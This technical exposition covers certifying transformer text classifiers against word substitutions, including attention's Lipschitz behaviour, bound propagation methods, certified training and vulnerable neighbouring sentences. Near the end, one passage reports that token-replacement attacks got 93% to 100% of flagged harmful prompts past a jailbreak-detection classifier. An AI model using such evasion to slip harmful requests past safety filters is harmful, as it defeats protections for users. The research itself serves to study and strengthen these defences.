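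After this correction, self-similarity falls on average from lower layers to higher ones in all three models. It starts at 1.0 in ELMo's input layer, which processes each word separately. GPT-2 has the lowest values, and the vectors in its last layer are almost as specific to their contexts as the measure allows. This is a problem for a developer who wants to draw boxes near the output so that the bounds pass through few layers, because vectors in late layers depend most on the sentence.

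Keeping a separate box for each meaning of a word, such as the two meanings of "bank", probably would not capture how its vectors vary. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have few meanings, but measurements show that their vectors are among the most context-specific. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts drives this variation more than the number of its senses.

Context also doesn't shift the embeddings of all the words in a sentence in the same way, so a verifier can't correct for it by subtracting one common shift. In ELMo, words in the same sentence become more alike in higher layers. In BERT they generally become less alike, though they remain more alike than random words, and in GPT-2 they are no more alike than random words. Subtracting a common shift might help with ELMo but would leave most of the problem in place for GPT-2.

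A second measure asks how well one fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's vectors. Stack the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give the matrix's extent in its main directions. The share that the single best direction accounts for is

$$\text{MEV}_\ell(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Maximum explainable variance (MEV) averages below 5% in every layer of all three models, again after subtracting a baseline, which here is the share of variance that one direction explains for randomly chosen words. In GPT-2's last layer nearly all vectors point the same way, so by this formula one direction must account for most of the variance in any collection of them. The low figure therefore means that a word's own best direction explains hardly more than a direction fitted to random words would, though people often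 quote it as the share of variance that a static vector explains.

Both the corrected and the raw figures matter for verification. A box bounds raw coordinates, so the box around one word's vectors can be small in absolute terms when those vectors lie in a narrow cone. But the vectors of other words lie in the same cone, and the classifier relies on the small differences between them, so even a small box can be wide compared with those differences.

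These measurements show that a vector does not stay nearly fixed from sentence to sentence in any of the three models, so the premise of the stored box is false. They do not count how many new vectors fall outside a box drawn from old ones, and cosines ignore a vector's length, which a box also constrains. The models date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than current ones, but current language models still mix information between tokens through attention.

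Ethayarajh also found that the best single direction for each word, used as a static vector, outperforms GloVe on many standard tests of word vectors. A developer could feed these vectors to the certified classifiers of the previous section and reuse the boxes safely. The classifier would benefit somewhat from pretraining, but its input vectors would not reflect each word's context.

### Attention has no single sensitivity constant

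There might be a way to reuse old bounds by allowing for the change of context. If a new sentence differs from an old one by a known amount, and the model can magnify a difference by at most some factor, then the new vectors must lie within a known distance of the old ones. Mathematicians call such a factor a Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

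$$\|f(X) - f(X')\| \le K\,\|X - X'\| \quad \text{for all } X, X'.$$

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. For any proposed $K$, some pair of inputs produces outputs more than $K$ times as far apart as the inputs. The theorem holds for every $p$-norm, including the Euclidean norm, and for any number of attention heads, provided the weight matrices are not zero.

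The idea of the proof is visible with tokens that are single numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Let $a$ be the product of the query and key weights. The output for token $i$ is then

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

If $x_i = 0$, all the exponents are 0, every weight is $1/N$, and the output is the plain mean $\bar{x}$. Now move $x_i$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The weight on token $j$ becomes approximately $\frac{1}{N}\bigl(1 + a\varepsilon(x_j - \bar{x})\bigr)$, so tokens above the mean gain weight if $a$ is positive, and tokens below it lose weight. This reweighting moves the output by $a\varepsilon$ times the variance of the tokens. The moved token is also one of the numbers in the average, which adds $\varepsilon/N$. The slope is therefore

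$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\text{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The variance can be as large as one likes, and so can the slope.

The three tokens $(0, s, -s)$ have mean 0 and variance $2s^2/3$. With all weights equal to 1, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore $(1 + 2s^2)/3$. The table gives this slope for several contexts, along with the exact output when the first token is 0.1 instead of 0.

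| The other two tokens | Slope at 0 | Output when the first token is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 and −3 | 6.3 | 0.62 |
| 10 and −10 | 67 | 5.76 |

The last column illustrates the problem of new contexts. The first token has the value 0.1 in every row, and only its neighbours differ. If a developer computed a box from only the contexts in the first two rows, the box would end at 0.10, but the context in the last row would produce 5.76, which is outside it.

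The slope doesn't stay that steep. With neighbours of 10 and −10, a first token of 0.5 gives an output of 9.9, and no value between −10 and 10 can raise the output above 10, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest input. So attention can be infinitely sensitive, in the sense of the theorem, and still have a finite output range on any bounded set of inputs. IBP can always compute an interval for it. The theorem rules out a universal bound on how much the vectors can differ for a given difference between contexts, but it doesn't show that a verifier must fail on a given sentence.

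Kim and colleagues also propose a form of attention that has a finite constant. It replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, so a token gives little weight to tokens far away from it. In the three-token example, the slope at $s = 10$ drops from 67 to about 1, and it stays below 1.65 for every $s$. The guarantee requires each head's query and key matrices to be identical. Otherwise, the constant can still be infinite. For $N$ tokens, their upper bound grows roughly with $\log N$ if one measures the largest single change in the output, and roughly with $\sqrt{N}\log N$ if one measures the Euclidean length of all the changes together. A developer who wants to certify BERT, or any other model already trained with dot-product attention, can't switch to the new formula without changing what the model computes.

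### Bounded inputs restore a constant

A transformer's inputs are always bounded. The tokeniser has a finite vocabulary and the model has a maximum input length, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set. Deeper in the network, layer normalisation limits the vectors' length. It subtracts the mean of a vector's $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which makes their squares average to 1. The vector then has length $\sqrt{d}$, or about 27.7 when $d = 768$. The learned scale and shift change this length, but they are fixed after training, so it still has an upper limit.

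The objection is correct. Kim and colleagues also note that dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded set of inputs, but that the constant depends on the size of the set. In the example, the slope grows with the square of $s$, so inputs ten times as large can make attention about a hundred times as sensitive.

According to the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the known bounds for dot-product attention hold within a ball of limited radius and grow with both the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. For a fixed radius, the tightest bound in the review grows with the square root of the number of tokens $n$, up to a constant factor.

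Some of that growth comes from adding up changes across positions. If all $n$ tokens put nearly all their attention on the same token, moving that token by 1 moves $n$ outputs by about 1 each, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is about $\sqrt{n}$. A text a hundred times as long therefore gives a constant ten times as large, although each output vector moves by only about 1. This part of the growth is harmless for a box around one word's vector and matters only when later layers combine many positions.

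A Lipschitz constant of this kind also cannot be used to compare contexts of different lengths. The inequality subtracts $X'$ from $X$, which requires both to have the same number of tokens, so it does not apply to a pair such as "Good film" and "hardly a good film". *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) avoids this problem by treating a sentence as a distribution of vectors. It measures the difference between two sentences by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the vectors of one sentence must move to become those of the other. This distance is defined even when the sentences have different lengths. The paper suggests using the theory to predict how far apart a model's contextual embeddings will be, given the difference between their contexts, which is close to what a verifier would need. Its general estimates assume bounded embeddings, a condition that a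 finite vocabulary satisfies.

The remaining issue is the size of the constant. When one function feeds into another, their constants multiply, so a factor of 10 in each of 12 layers gives $10^{12}$ for the whole stack. This product is only an upper limit on the true constant, and usually a loose one, but a verifier can compute it quickly.

Layer normalisation bounds the inputs, but it also makes the product larger because it can divide by a very small standard deviation. To avoid division by zero, implementations add a small number to the variance, $10^{-5}$ in GPT-2. The steepest possible slope of one normalisation, before the learned scale, is then $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}}$, or about 316. The 12-layer GPT-2 has two normalisations per layer. Even if everything between them had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product over all 24 would be about $10^{60}$. This bound is sound and finite, but too large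 to certify any change of context, even replacing one word with a synonym.

No real sentence should come near that worst case, which would require vectors whose entries are almost equal at every layer and inputs that differ in the direction each layer magnifies most. A constant that holds for all inputs has to allow for such vectors, while a bound computed for one sentence only has to cover the vectors that the sentence and its permitted changes can produce.

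### Two sound ways to handle a new sentence

The verifier can instead discard the old contextual boxes and compute new ones for every sentence. It starts from the static token table, where a box around a word and its substitutes is valid in any sentence, adds the known position vectors, and propagates the bounds through the attention layers. In the toy model's sentence "hardly a good film", the table gives "good" the interval [0.5, 0.9], "hardly" and "scarcely" together [−0.9, −0.7], and "film" [0, 0.1]. The attention step averages the first two intervals, so "good" gets [−0.2, 0.1]. With the bias, the score lies in [−0.5, −0.1], so the verifier certifies all twelve versions, this time as negative.

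Here the fresh computation gave the opposite answer to the stale box, and it covered the joint swap that the one-at-a-time measurements missed. The computation was easy because the toy model's attention weights were fixed. In a real model the weights also depend on the words, so the verifier has to bound the weights, the values and their products together at every layer. This is full-model verification, and how tight the bounds can be kept in a deep network is a separate problem. The verifier also has to repeat the work for each sentence.

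In models like GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If many inputs begin with the same fixed instructions, the contextual embeddings of those instructions are the same whatever follows, so a verifier can compute them once and reuse them exactly, up to the first token that differs. BERT does not allow this reuse because its tokens attend in both directions.

The other option is to choose in advance a region large enough to hold vectors from unseen sentences, and to certify the whole region. For two-word texts in the toy model, any pair of numbers with at least 0.35 for the first word and at least 0 for the second scores at least 0.05, whichever text produced them. The proof therefore applies to a new text in which "good" gets 0.6 and its neighbour gets 0, because that pair lies in the region.

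For a single unaltered text, this gains nothing, since running the classifier on the two numbers would give the same answer with less computation. The region becomes useful when it holds the vectors of every permitted version of the new text. Showing that it does requires either bounds on the contextual embeddings, which the verifier must again propagate from the token table, or some other reason to believe that the vectors stay inside. Regions built from many example sentences rely on the latter, and only an experiment can show how often new sentences fall inside them.

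## Propagating bounds through a whole transformer

Recomputing the bounds for every sentence, starting from the static token table, is sound in any context, but useful only if the bounds are still narrow at the output. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers. Its bounds are fairly tight for one layer and much looser by the third.

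The perturbation set is a ball instead of a list of synonyms. The verifier picks one or two positions in the sentence and lets the word vector at each move to any point within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, while the other words stay fixed. It then computes a lower bound on the correct class's score minus the other class's. If that bound is above zero, no point in the ball changes the answer. A binary search finds the largest $\epsilon$ for which the bound stays above zero, called the certified radius.

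### Why attention is hard to bound

Most of the layers discussed so far either multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights or apply a function to one number at a time, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. The score between two tokens is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, and changing one word can alter both factors in each product. The softmax then divides one uncertain number by another, and the last step multiplies the resulting uncertain weights by uncertain values.

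Attention also makes every position depend on every other. A backward verifier such as CROWN writes each value as a linear function of the layer before, then of the layer before that, until it reaches the input. Because of attention, each step needs a matrix of coefficients for every pair of words, or 1,024 matrices for a 32-word sentence. If the network processed each word separately, each step would need only 32.

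### Linear bounds for products and the softmax

Shi and colleagues enclose each product between two planes. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ lies in $[l_y, u_y]$, then

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Expanding $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \ge 0$ gives the left inequality, and expanding $(x-l_x)(u_y-y) \ge 0$ gives the right one. Shi and colleagues prove that no other bounding plane has a smaller total gap from the product over the rectangle.

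Suppose a word can shift a number $t$ anywhere in [−1, 1], and this makes the query $2+t$ and the key $2-t$. Their product is $4-t^2$, which lies in [3, 4]. IBP bounds the query and key separately, each in [1, 3], so it returns [1, 9] for the product. The lower plane is query + key − 1, which equals 3 because $t$ cancels. The upper plane is 3 × query + key − 3, which equals $5+2t$ and is at most 7. The planes give [3, 7], half as wide as the IBP interval.

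For the softmax, the verifier first bounds each exponential from above by the straight line between its endpoints and from below by a tangent. The sum of these exponentials becomes a denominator, so its lower bound must be positive. A tangent to $e^x$ at the point $d$ is positive at the left end $l$ of the interval only if $d < l+1$, so Shi and colleagues set $d$ to the interval's midpoint or $l + 0.99$, whichever is smaller. They also bound the reciprocal of the sum with a line above and a tangent below. To divide by the sum, they multiply by this reciprocal, using the product planes again. They use the planes once more to multiply the weights by the values.

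### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

The verifier runs forward through each attention layer to avoid the matrices for every pair of words. It writes the bounds on every value directly as linear functions of the perturbed word vectors, so the fixed words need no coefficients.

The forward method is looser, however. To compute a lower bound at an affine layer, it uses an input's lower bound where the weight is positive and its upper bound where the weight is negative, so the gap between the bounds is multiplied by $|W|$, as in IBP. The backward method multiplies the coefficients by $W$ itself, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Shi and colleagues therefore run backward through the layers outside attention. When the backward pass reaches the nearest earlier attention layer, it inserts the linear functions that the forward pass computed there.

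The comparison used models with a quarter of the usual width. On Yelp reviews, propagating bounds forward throughout gave a certified radius of 0.576 in 12.4 seconds, and propagating them backward throughout gave 0.867 in 140.4 seconds. Combining the two gave 0.866 in 26.0 seconds.

### How the certified radius shrinks with depth

For the main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two and three layers from scratch on Yelp and SST. Each model had four attention heads and represented each token with 256 numbers. In each setting, they took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words and computed a radius for every position. The table gives the smallest radius in each sentence, measured in the Euclidean norm and averaged over the ten sentences.

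To find an upper limit on the true radius, they tried every word in the vocabulary at each position and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the label.

| Dataset and layers | Nearest label-changing word | Radius from linear bounds | Radius from IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.695 | 0.384 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.773 | 0.116 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.826 | 0.042 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
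| SST, 1 layer | 0.560 | 0.418 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.520 | 0.305 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.497 | 0.169 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The linear bounds certify about three quarters of the distance to the nearest label-changing word with one layer on SST, but only 5% with three layers on Yelp. Loose bounds may not explain all of the uncertified distance, because the search tries only the vectors of real words, and a closer point between words might also change the label. But as layers are added on Yelp, the nearest label-changing word gets slightly further away while the certified radius shrinks ninefold. The deeper networks don't seem easier to fool, so most of the decline probably comes from the bounds. The sample is only ten sentences, but a ninefold drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

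The radius that IBP certifies shrinks by a factor of roughly 300 to 1,000 with each added layer. A radius of $4.3 \times 10^{-10}$ is sound but useless, since no other word's vector is likely to be that close. On Yelp sentences of at most 16 words, the linear bounds certify radii of 0.242, 0.060 and 0.023 for one, two and three layers when two word vectors may change at once.

Part of the collapse comes from the product planes. The gap between the product and its lower plane is $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$. It is largest when $x$ and $y$ are both at their upper bounds, where it equals the product of the two interval widths. If earlier layers double both widths, the largest gap quadruples. Each attention score adds up many such products, 64 in a model with 256 numbers per token and four heads.

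The softmax magnifies the uncertainty further. Suppose a token divides its attention between two others whose scores both lie in $[-w, w]$. The weight on the first is between 0.45 and 0.55 for $w = 0.1$, between 0.12 and 0.88 for $w = 1$, and between 0.00005 and 0.99995 for $w = 5$. At $w = 5$, the bounds allow either token to get almost all the attention. The next layer starts from these wider intervals and widens them again. The only way to compensate is to start with a smaller ball.

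IBP's radii are so small that the products of widths hardly matter. The radii probably shrink exponentially with depth because repeated multiplication by $|W|$ widens the intervals by a similar factor at each layer.

All these figures are for transformers with simplified layer normalisation. Shi and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector but do not divide by the standard deviation. When they restored the division, the one-layer Yelp model was about as accurate (91.7% compared with 91.5%), but its certified radius fell to 0.008. The nearest word that changed the label was also much further away, at 15.1, so the certified radius covered only about 0.05% of the distance to it, down from 55% in the simplified model.

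The standard deviation is computed from the squared difference between each coordinate and the mean. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the lower limit on its square is zero. When this happens at many coordinates, the lower limit on the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a very large upper limit. A developer can leave out the division when training a new model, but BERT's pretrained weights depend on it. Shi and colleagues left BERT out of their experiments because methods at the time could not verify it tightly.

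### Training a transformer for tight bounds

Xu and colleagues used linear relaxation to extend certified training to transformers. In a transformer, the same token vector feeds the query, the key, the value and the connection that skips the attention step. The backward pass adds up the coefficients from all four routes before it moves to the previous layer, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel, as they do in $x - x$. The bounds are also differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to tighten them.

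Xu and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classification with synonym substitutions, which are closer to what an attacker would do than perturbations within a ball around a vector. The verifier computes a linear lower bound on the score, with a constant and one term for each word. Replacing a word changes only that word's term. If at most $n$ words may change, the verifier can go through the sentence word by word and record the lowest total for each number of substitutions used so far. This dynamic program finds the minimum of the linear bound without listing every combination of substitutions.

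For example, suppose the bound for the original sentence is 0.8, and the worst substitutions at three positions lower it by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With at most two substitutions, the lowest value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The simplex that Huang and colleagues used for static vectors would subtract twice the largest change and give 0.2.

Unlike the simplex, this method works with contextual embeddings. Only the bound has to be a sum of terms. The model can mix the words in any way, because the linear function lies below the model's score for every permitted version of the sentence.

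Xu and colleagues reported the best certified results for a transformer at the time. But their method changes the model's weights, so it doesn't certify the original model.

### Tighter bounds for the same network

Researchers have also tried to tighten the bounds without retraining. DeepT, a 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues, describes the possible values with a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient between −1 and 1. Two values that share a coefficient stay linked, so the zonotope for $x - x$ is the single point 0. DeepT's multi-norm version can also limit several coefficients jointly. For instance, it can represent a Euclidean ball exactly by requiring the squares of the coefficients to add up to at most 1, instead of enclosing the ball in a box. This matters in high dimensions, because the corners of even the smallest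 enclosing box are far outside the ball. In 256 dimensions, they are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) revisit the planes of Shi and colleagues in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Every product has a second upper plane, $l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$, which is tighter in some parts of the rectangle and looser in others. Taking the smaller of the two planes at each point gives a tighter bound, but that bound is only piecewise linear. Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially as the verifier moved through the network.

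Liu and colleagues write the smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ as $a - \text{ReLU}(a-b)$. Methods for bounding ReLU already exist, and one lower bound on $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives a new upper plane:

$$xy \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the second plane. In the example with query $2+t$ and key $2-t$, the planes are $5+2t$ and $5-2t$, each with a maximum of 7. With $\alpha = 1/2$, $t$ cancels and the upper limit is 5, closer to the true maximum of 4. The method combines the lower plane with a second one in the same way.

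A fast version sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule, so it would still return 7 here. A slower version adjusts all the values of $\alpha$ together by gradient ascent to raise the lower limit on the final classification margin. Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid limit, so the search can stop as soon as the limit is above zero.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models, with 140 verification tasks per model, using balls in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates) around one word. With one layer, the certified radii were about the same as with the original planes. With six layers, the rule increased the radius by a factor of up to 1.8 and the search by up to 3.6. The search was much slower, averaging 973.5 seconds per task for the six-layer SST model, compared with 11.4 for the original planes. In one case it found a smaller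 radius than the original planes did.

Those factors are the largest gains, and the typical gain may be far smaller. In a separate test on a three-layer SST model with a fixed ball size, the search raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. A tighter softmax relaxation raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%.

Even the largest gain offsets the loss from adding only about one layer on Yelp. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on that dataset, the $\ell_1$ radius shrank by a factor of 3.7 from one layer to two and by a factor of 2.6 from two to three.

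Exact verification would remove the looseness. Liu and colleagues mention an exact method for transformers with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. The method turns verification into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, which is harder to scale to large networks.

### Inserting and deleting words

The perturbation sets described so far keep the number of words fixed. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier that also covers insertions and deletions. The user lists editing rules and limits how often each may apply. In one of the paper's examples, the first rule deletes "to" or "the" at most once, and the second replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies" at most once. These rules permit nine versions of "To the movie", including the original.

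Deleting "to" moves "the" from second place to first, so a bound computed with its old position vector would be wrong. ARC-Tran keeps the token and position vectors separate. If token $j$ of the original text ends up in position $i$, its vector is $t_j + p_i$, where $t_j$ comes from the token table and $p_i$ is the vector for position $i$.

ARC, an earlier verifier for LSTMs, bounds whole groups of edited versions together instead of checking each one separately. A group contains all the versions whose first $i$ words come from the first $j$ words of the original. This works because an LSTM's next state depends only on its current state and the next word, but in a decoder, the type of transformer behind GPT models, each state depends on all the tokens before it.

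Zhang and colleagues solve this by computing attention as a running average. Let $q$ be the query of the last token, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ the keys and values of the tokens up to it. Starting from $g_1 = q k_1$ and $f_1 = v_1$, the model can compute

$$f_i = \sigma(qk_i - g_{i-1})\,v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - qk_i)\,f_{i-1}, \qquad g_i = \log\bigl(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{qk_i}\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $f_i$ is the weighted average of the values so far, and $g_i$ is the logarithm of their total weight before normalisation. If all the scores are equal, token $i$ gets the weight $1/i$ and $f_i$ is the ordinary mean. After the last token, $f_n$ is exactly the output of attention. The verifier can therefore track bounds on $f$ and $g$ from word to word, much as it would for an LSTM.

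According to the paper, training with ARC-Tran makes models more robust to such edits than earlier techniques, and the verifier certifies a high share of their answers. The equivalence covers a single attention layer, so it does not address how bounds loosen in deep networks.

### How large the certified models are

The largest transformers that Liu and colleagues verified have six layers and represent each token with 512 numbers. They have about 9.4 million weights, not counting the token embeddings. BERT-base has about 85 million by the same count, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Other verifiers may have handled larger networks, but even a network a hundred times the size of these six-layer models would have less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters.

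The inputs are also short. Shi and colleagues verified sentences of up to 32 words, while GPT-3 accepts about 2,000 tokens and many newer models accept far more. Liu and colleagues do not report sentence lengths.

It is also unclear whether any of the verified models was pretrained. Shi and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Liu and colleagues included TinyBERT, a four-layer network that its developers trained to imitate BERT, but don't say whether they kept its pretrained weights. Their TinyBERT reached 80.9% accuracy on SST, below the 82.6% of their ordinary one-layer transformer, which would be surprising if they had kept those weights.

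A certified radius may also cover very few real sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector can contain few sensible substitutes for that word.

### A linear recurrence instead of attention

If attention is what makes the bounds loose, a developer could build a classifier without it. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies this for a small linear state-space model. Models of this family, which includes the language model Mamba, read one token at a time and keep a running state. In the linear version, the state after token $t$ is

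$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the token's static vector and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are fixed after training. The final score is a linear function of the last state and the last token vector.

Suppose every coordinate of every token vector may shift by at most $\delta$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the largest row sums of $|A|$ and $|B|$. IBP's interval for any coordinate of the state then extends at most

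$$\delta b\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1})$$

on either side of its centre. If $a$ is below 1, this never exceeds $\delta b/(1-a)$, however long the text is. Thapliyal therefore adds a penalty in training whenever $a$ is above 1.

The test model had only eight numbers in its state and classified online comments as toxic or not, reading up to 64 tokens of each. The penalty lowered $a$ from 1.091 to 0.999. After 64 tokens, the formula gives a half-width of about $62\,\delta b$ with the penalty and $2{,}900\,\delta b$ without it. For $\delta = 0.0001$, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified comments that had a certificate from 41% to 59%. For $\delta = 0.001$, it raised the share from 0.3% to 26%. These values of $\delta$ are tiny, and the smaller one is well below the average shift that a single typing error causes in a word's vector.

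Thapliyal describes the intervals as exact and the condition $a < 1$ as the threshold for certification, but neither is true in general. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15% at each step, so after 64 steps a change has shrunk to less than 1/30,000 of its original size. IBP removes the minus sign, so its intervals grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, and by a factor of more than 100,000 over 64 steps. Backward linear bounds would be exact here, because the whole model is linear and needs no relaxation. The paper notes in its limitations that linear methods such as CROWN could certify more examples.

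Another stated limit is that the guarantee does not cover attention or models, such as Mamba, whose state update depends on the input. It also does not cover the larger classifier in the same paper, which flags prompts that try to make a language model produce harmful content. That classifier takes vectors from Mamba's static token table as input and has nonlinear layers. A logistic regression on the average of the same vectors separated harmful from harmless prompts at least as well as the classifier on all three benchmarks in the paper.

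Such a regression can be certified in one line, although the paper claims it cannot offer a guarantee. If no coordinate of any token vector shifts by more than $\delta$, no coordinate of their average does either, so the score changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

Thapliyal also attacked the larger classifier by replacing tokens in 30 harmful prompts it had flagged. An attacker who could see only the classifier's scores got 93% of the prompts past it within ten replacements, and one who could compute gradients got all of them past.

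## Certified sentences with vulnerable neighbours

A certificate for one sentence doesn't cover a second sentence that differs by a word outside the synonym lists. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this limit on classifiers with certified training. For most of the test sentences, changing one or two words produced a natural-looking sentence in which a single synonym swap changed the model's answer.

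In one of their examples, a bag-of-words model with certified training had to classify a film review as positive or negative. The reviewer wrote that the film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". When the researchers replaced "grease" with "musicals", the model gave the new sentence a 60% probability of being negative. But when they also replaced "bad" with its listed synonym "unhealthy", the model gave it a 67% probability of being positive.

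### First-order and second-order robustness

The paper uses the name first-order robustness for what a certificate proves, namely that the model $F$ gives the same answer on every version of a test sentence $x$ in $S(x)$. For second-order robustness, let $B_k(x)$ be the set of natural sentences that differ from $x$ in at most $k$ words, and let $\tilde{x} \oplus p$ be the sentence $\tilde{x}$ after one synonym swap $p$. The model is second-order robust at $x$ if

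$$F(\tilde{x} \oplus p) = F(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B_k(x) \text{ and every listed swap } p.$$

A neighbour $\tilde{x}$ that breaks this condition is a vulnerable example. It doesn't need to mean the same as $x$, and the model may give the two sentences different answers, because the condition only compares $\tilde{x}$ with its own synonym version.

### Searching for a vulnerable neighbour

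The search first runs the model on each word of $x$ that has listed synonyms, and on each of those synonyms, one word at a time. It picks the synonym pair whose scores differ most, then looks for a context in which swapping one word for the other changes the model's answer.

To build neighbours, the search hides one word at a time and asks DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to fill the gap. It keeps up to 20 of the likeliest words for each gap and discards any that score too far below the best one. For $k=2$, the researchers tried every neighbour. For $k=6$ there are too many, so they used a beam search, which keeps the 20 most promising sentences after each round and changes one more word in each. Let $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ be the smaller and larger of the probabilities of "positive" that the model gives to the neighbour with and without the swap. The search ranks neighbours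 by

$$-\log(1-q_{\min}) - \log q_{\max},$$

which is small when the model is confident that one version is negative and the other positive. It stops as soon as the two versions get different answers.

### Success rates

The experiments used the 872 validation sentences of SST-2. The bag-of-words model, CNN and LSTM took GloVe vectors as input and had one hidden layer each. The researchers trained each of these models once normally and once with IBP. They also trained a three-layer transformer normally and a certified version using linear relaxation. The synonym pairs came from the lists used in certified training.

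The table gives the percentage of sentences for which each search succeeded. The genetic search is the ordinary attack on the test sentence itself, and the researchers ran it on only 100 sentences. The last column is the average number of words that the beam search changed to reach a vulnerable neighbour, not counting the synonym swap.

| Model and training | Genetic search | Neighbours, up to 2 words | Neighbours, up to 6 words | Words changed |
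|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, ordinary | 57.0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 1.2 |
| CNN, ordinary | 62.0 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| LSTM, ordinary | 60.0 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 73.0 | 95.4 | 98.0 | 1.1 |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 41.0 | 94.3 | 98.7 | 1.4 |
| Bag of words, certified | 28.0 | 81.5 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| CNN, certified | 23.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 1.3 |
| LSTM, certified | 24.0 | 62.9 | 77.5 | 1.8 |
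| Transformer, certified | 56.0 | 91.2 | 96.2 | 1.3 |

Certified training made vulnerable neighbours harder to find for every model, most of all for the LSTM. But for the CNN and the transformer, the difference was only about two to four points, much less than the drop in the genetic search's success.

BERT-base has no certified row because the researchers knew of no effective robust training method for it. It was the only pretrained model in the experiment and had ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment did not directly test a certified pretrained model. It would be surprising if such a model were immune, since BERT-base with ordinary training had vulnerable neighbours almost everywhere.

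### Are these neighbours real failures?

A flipped answer is an error only if the swap leaves the sentiment unchanged. The researchers asked annotators to judge the sentences from 100 successful beam searches. On a scale from 1 (certainly altered by a computer) to 5 (certainly original), the original sentences averaged 3.87 and the neighbours 3.63, so most of the neighbours read about as well as the originals. The synonym swap preserved the annotators' sentiment rating in 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the neighbours.

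The 71% may be too low. Annotators could rate a sentence positive, negative or neutral, but the researchers counted a pair as matching only if both versions were positive or both negative. A pair rated neutral before and after the swap therefore counted as a change of meaning. Vulnerable neighbours are probably neutral more often than ordinary reviews, because the search looks for sentences near the model's boundary between the two classes.

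Some of the swaps are plainly bad, though. In one example for the certified CNN, "a tender, heartfelt family drama" becomes "a somber, heartfelt funeral drama", and the swap then replaces "heartfelt" with "deepest". A model that changes its answer there has hardly made a mistake. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Those attacks differ from the one in *Double Perturbation*, so the figure doesn't carry over, but it is a reason to discount the results using the 71%. If the 71% held for the certified CNN, about 68% of the test sentences would still have a neighbour where the changed answer is a real inconsistency.

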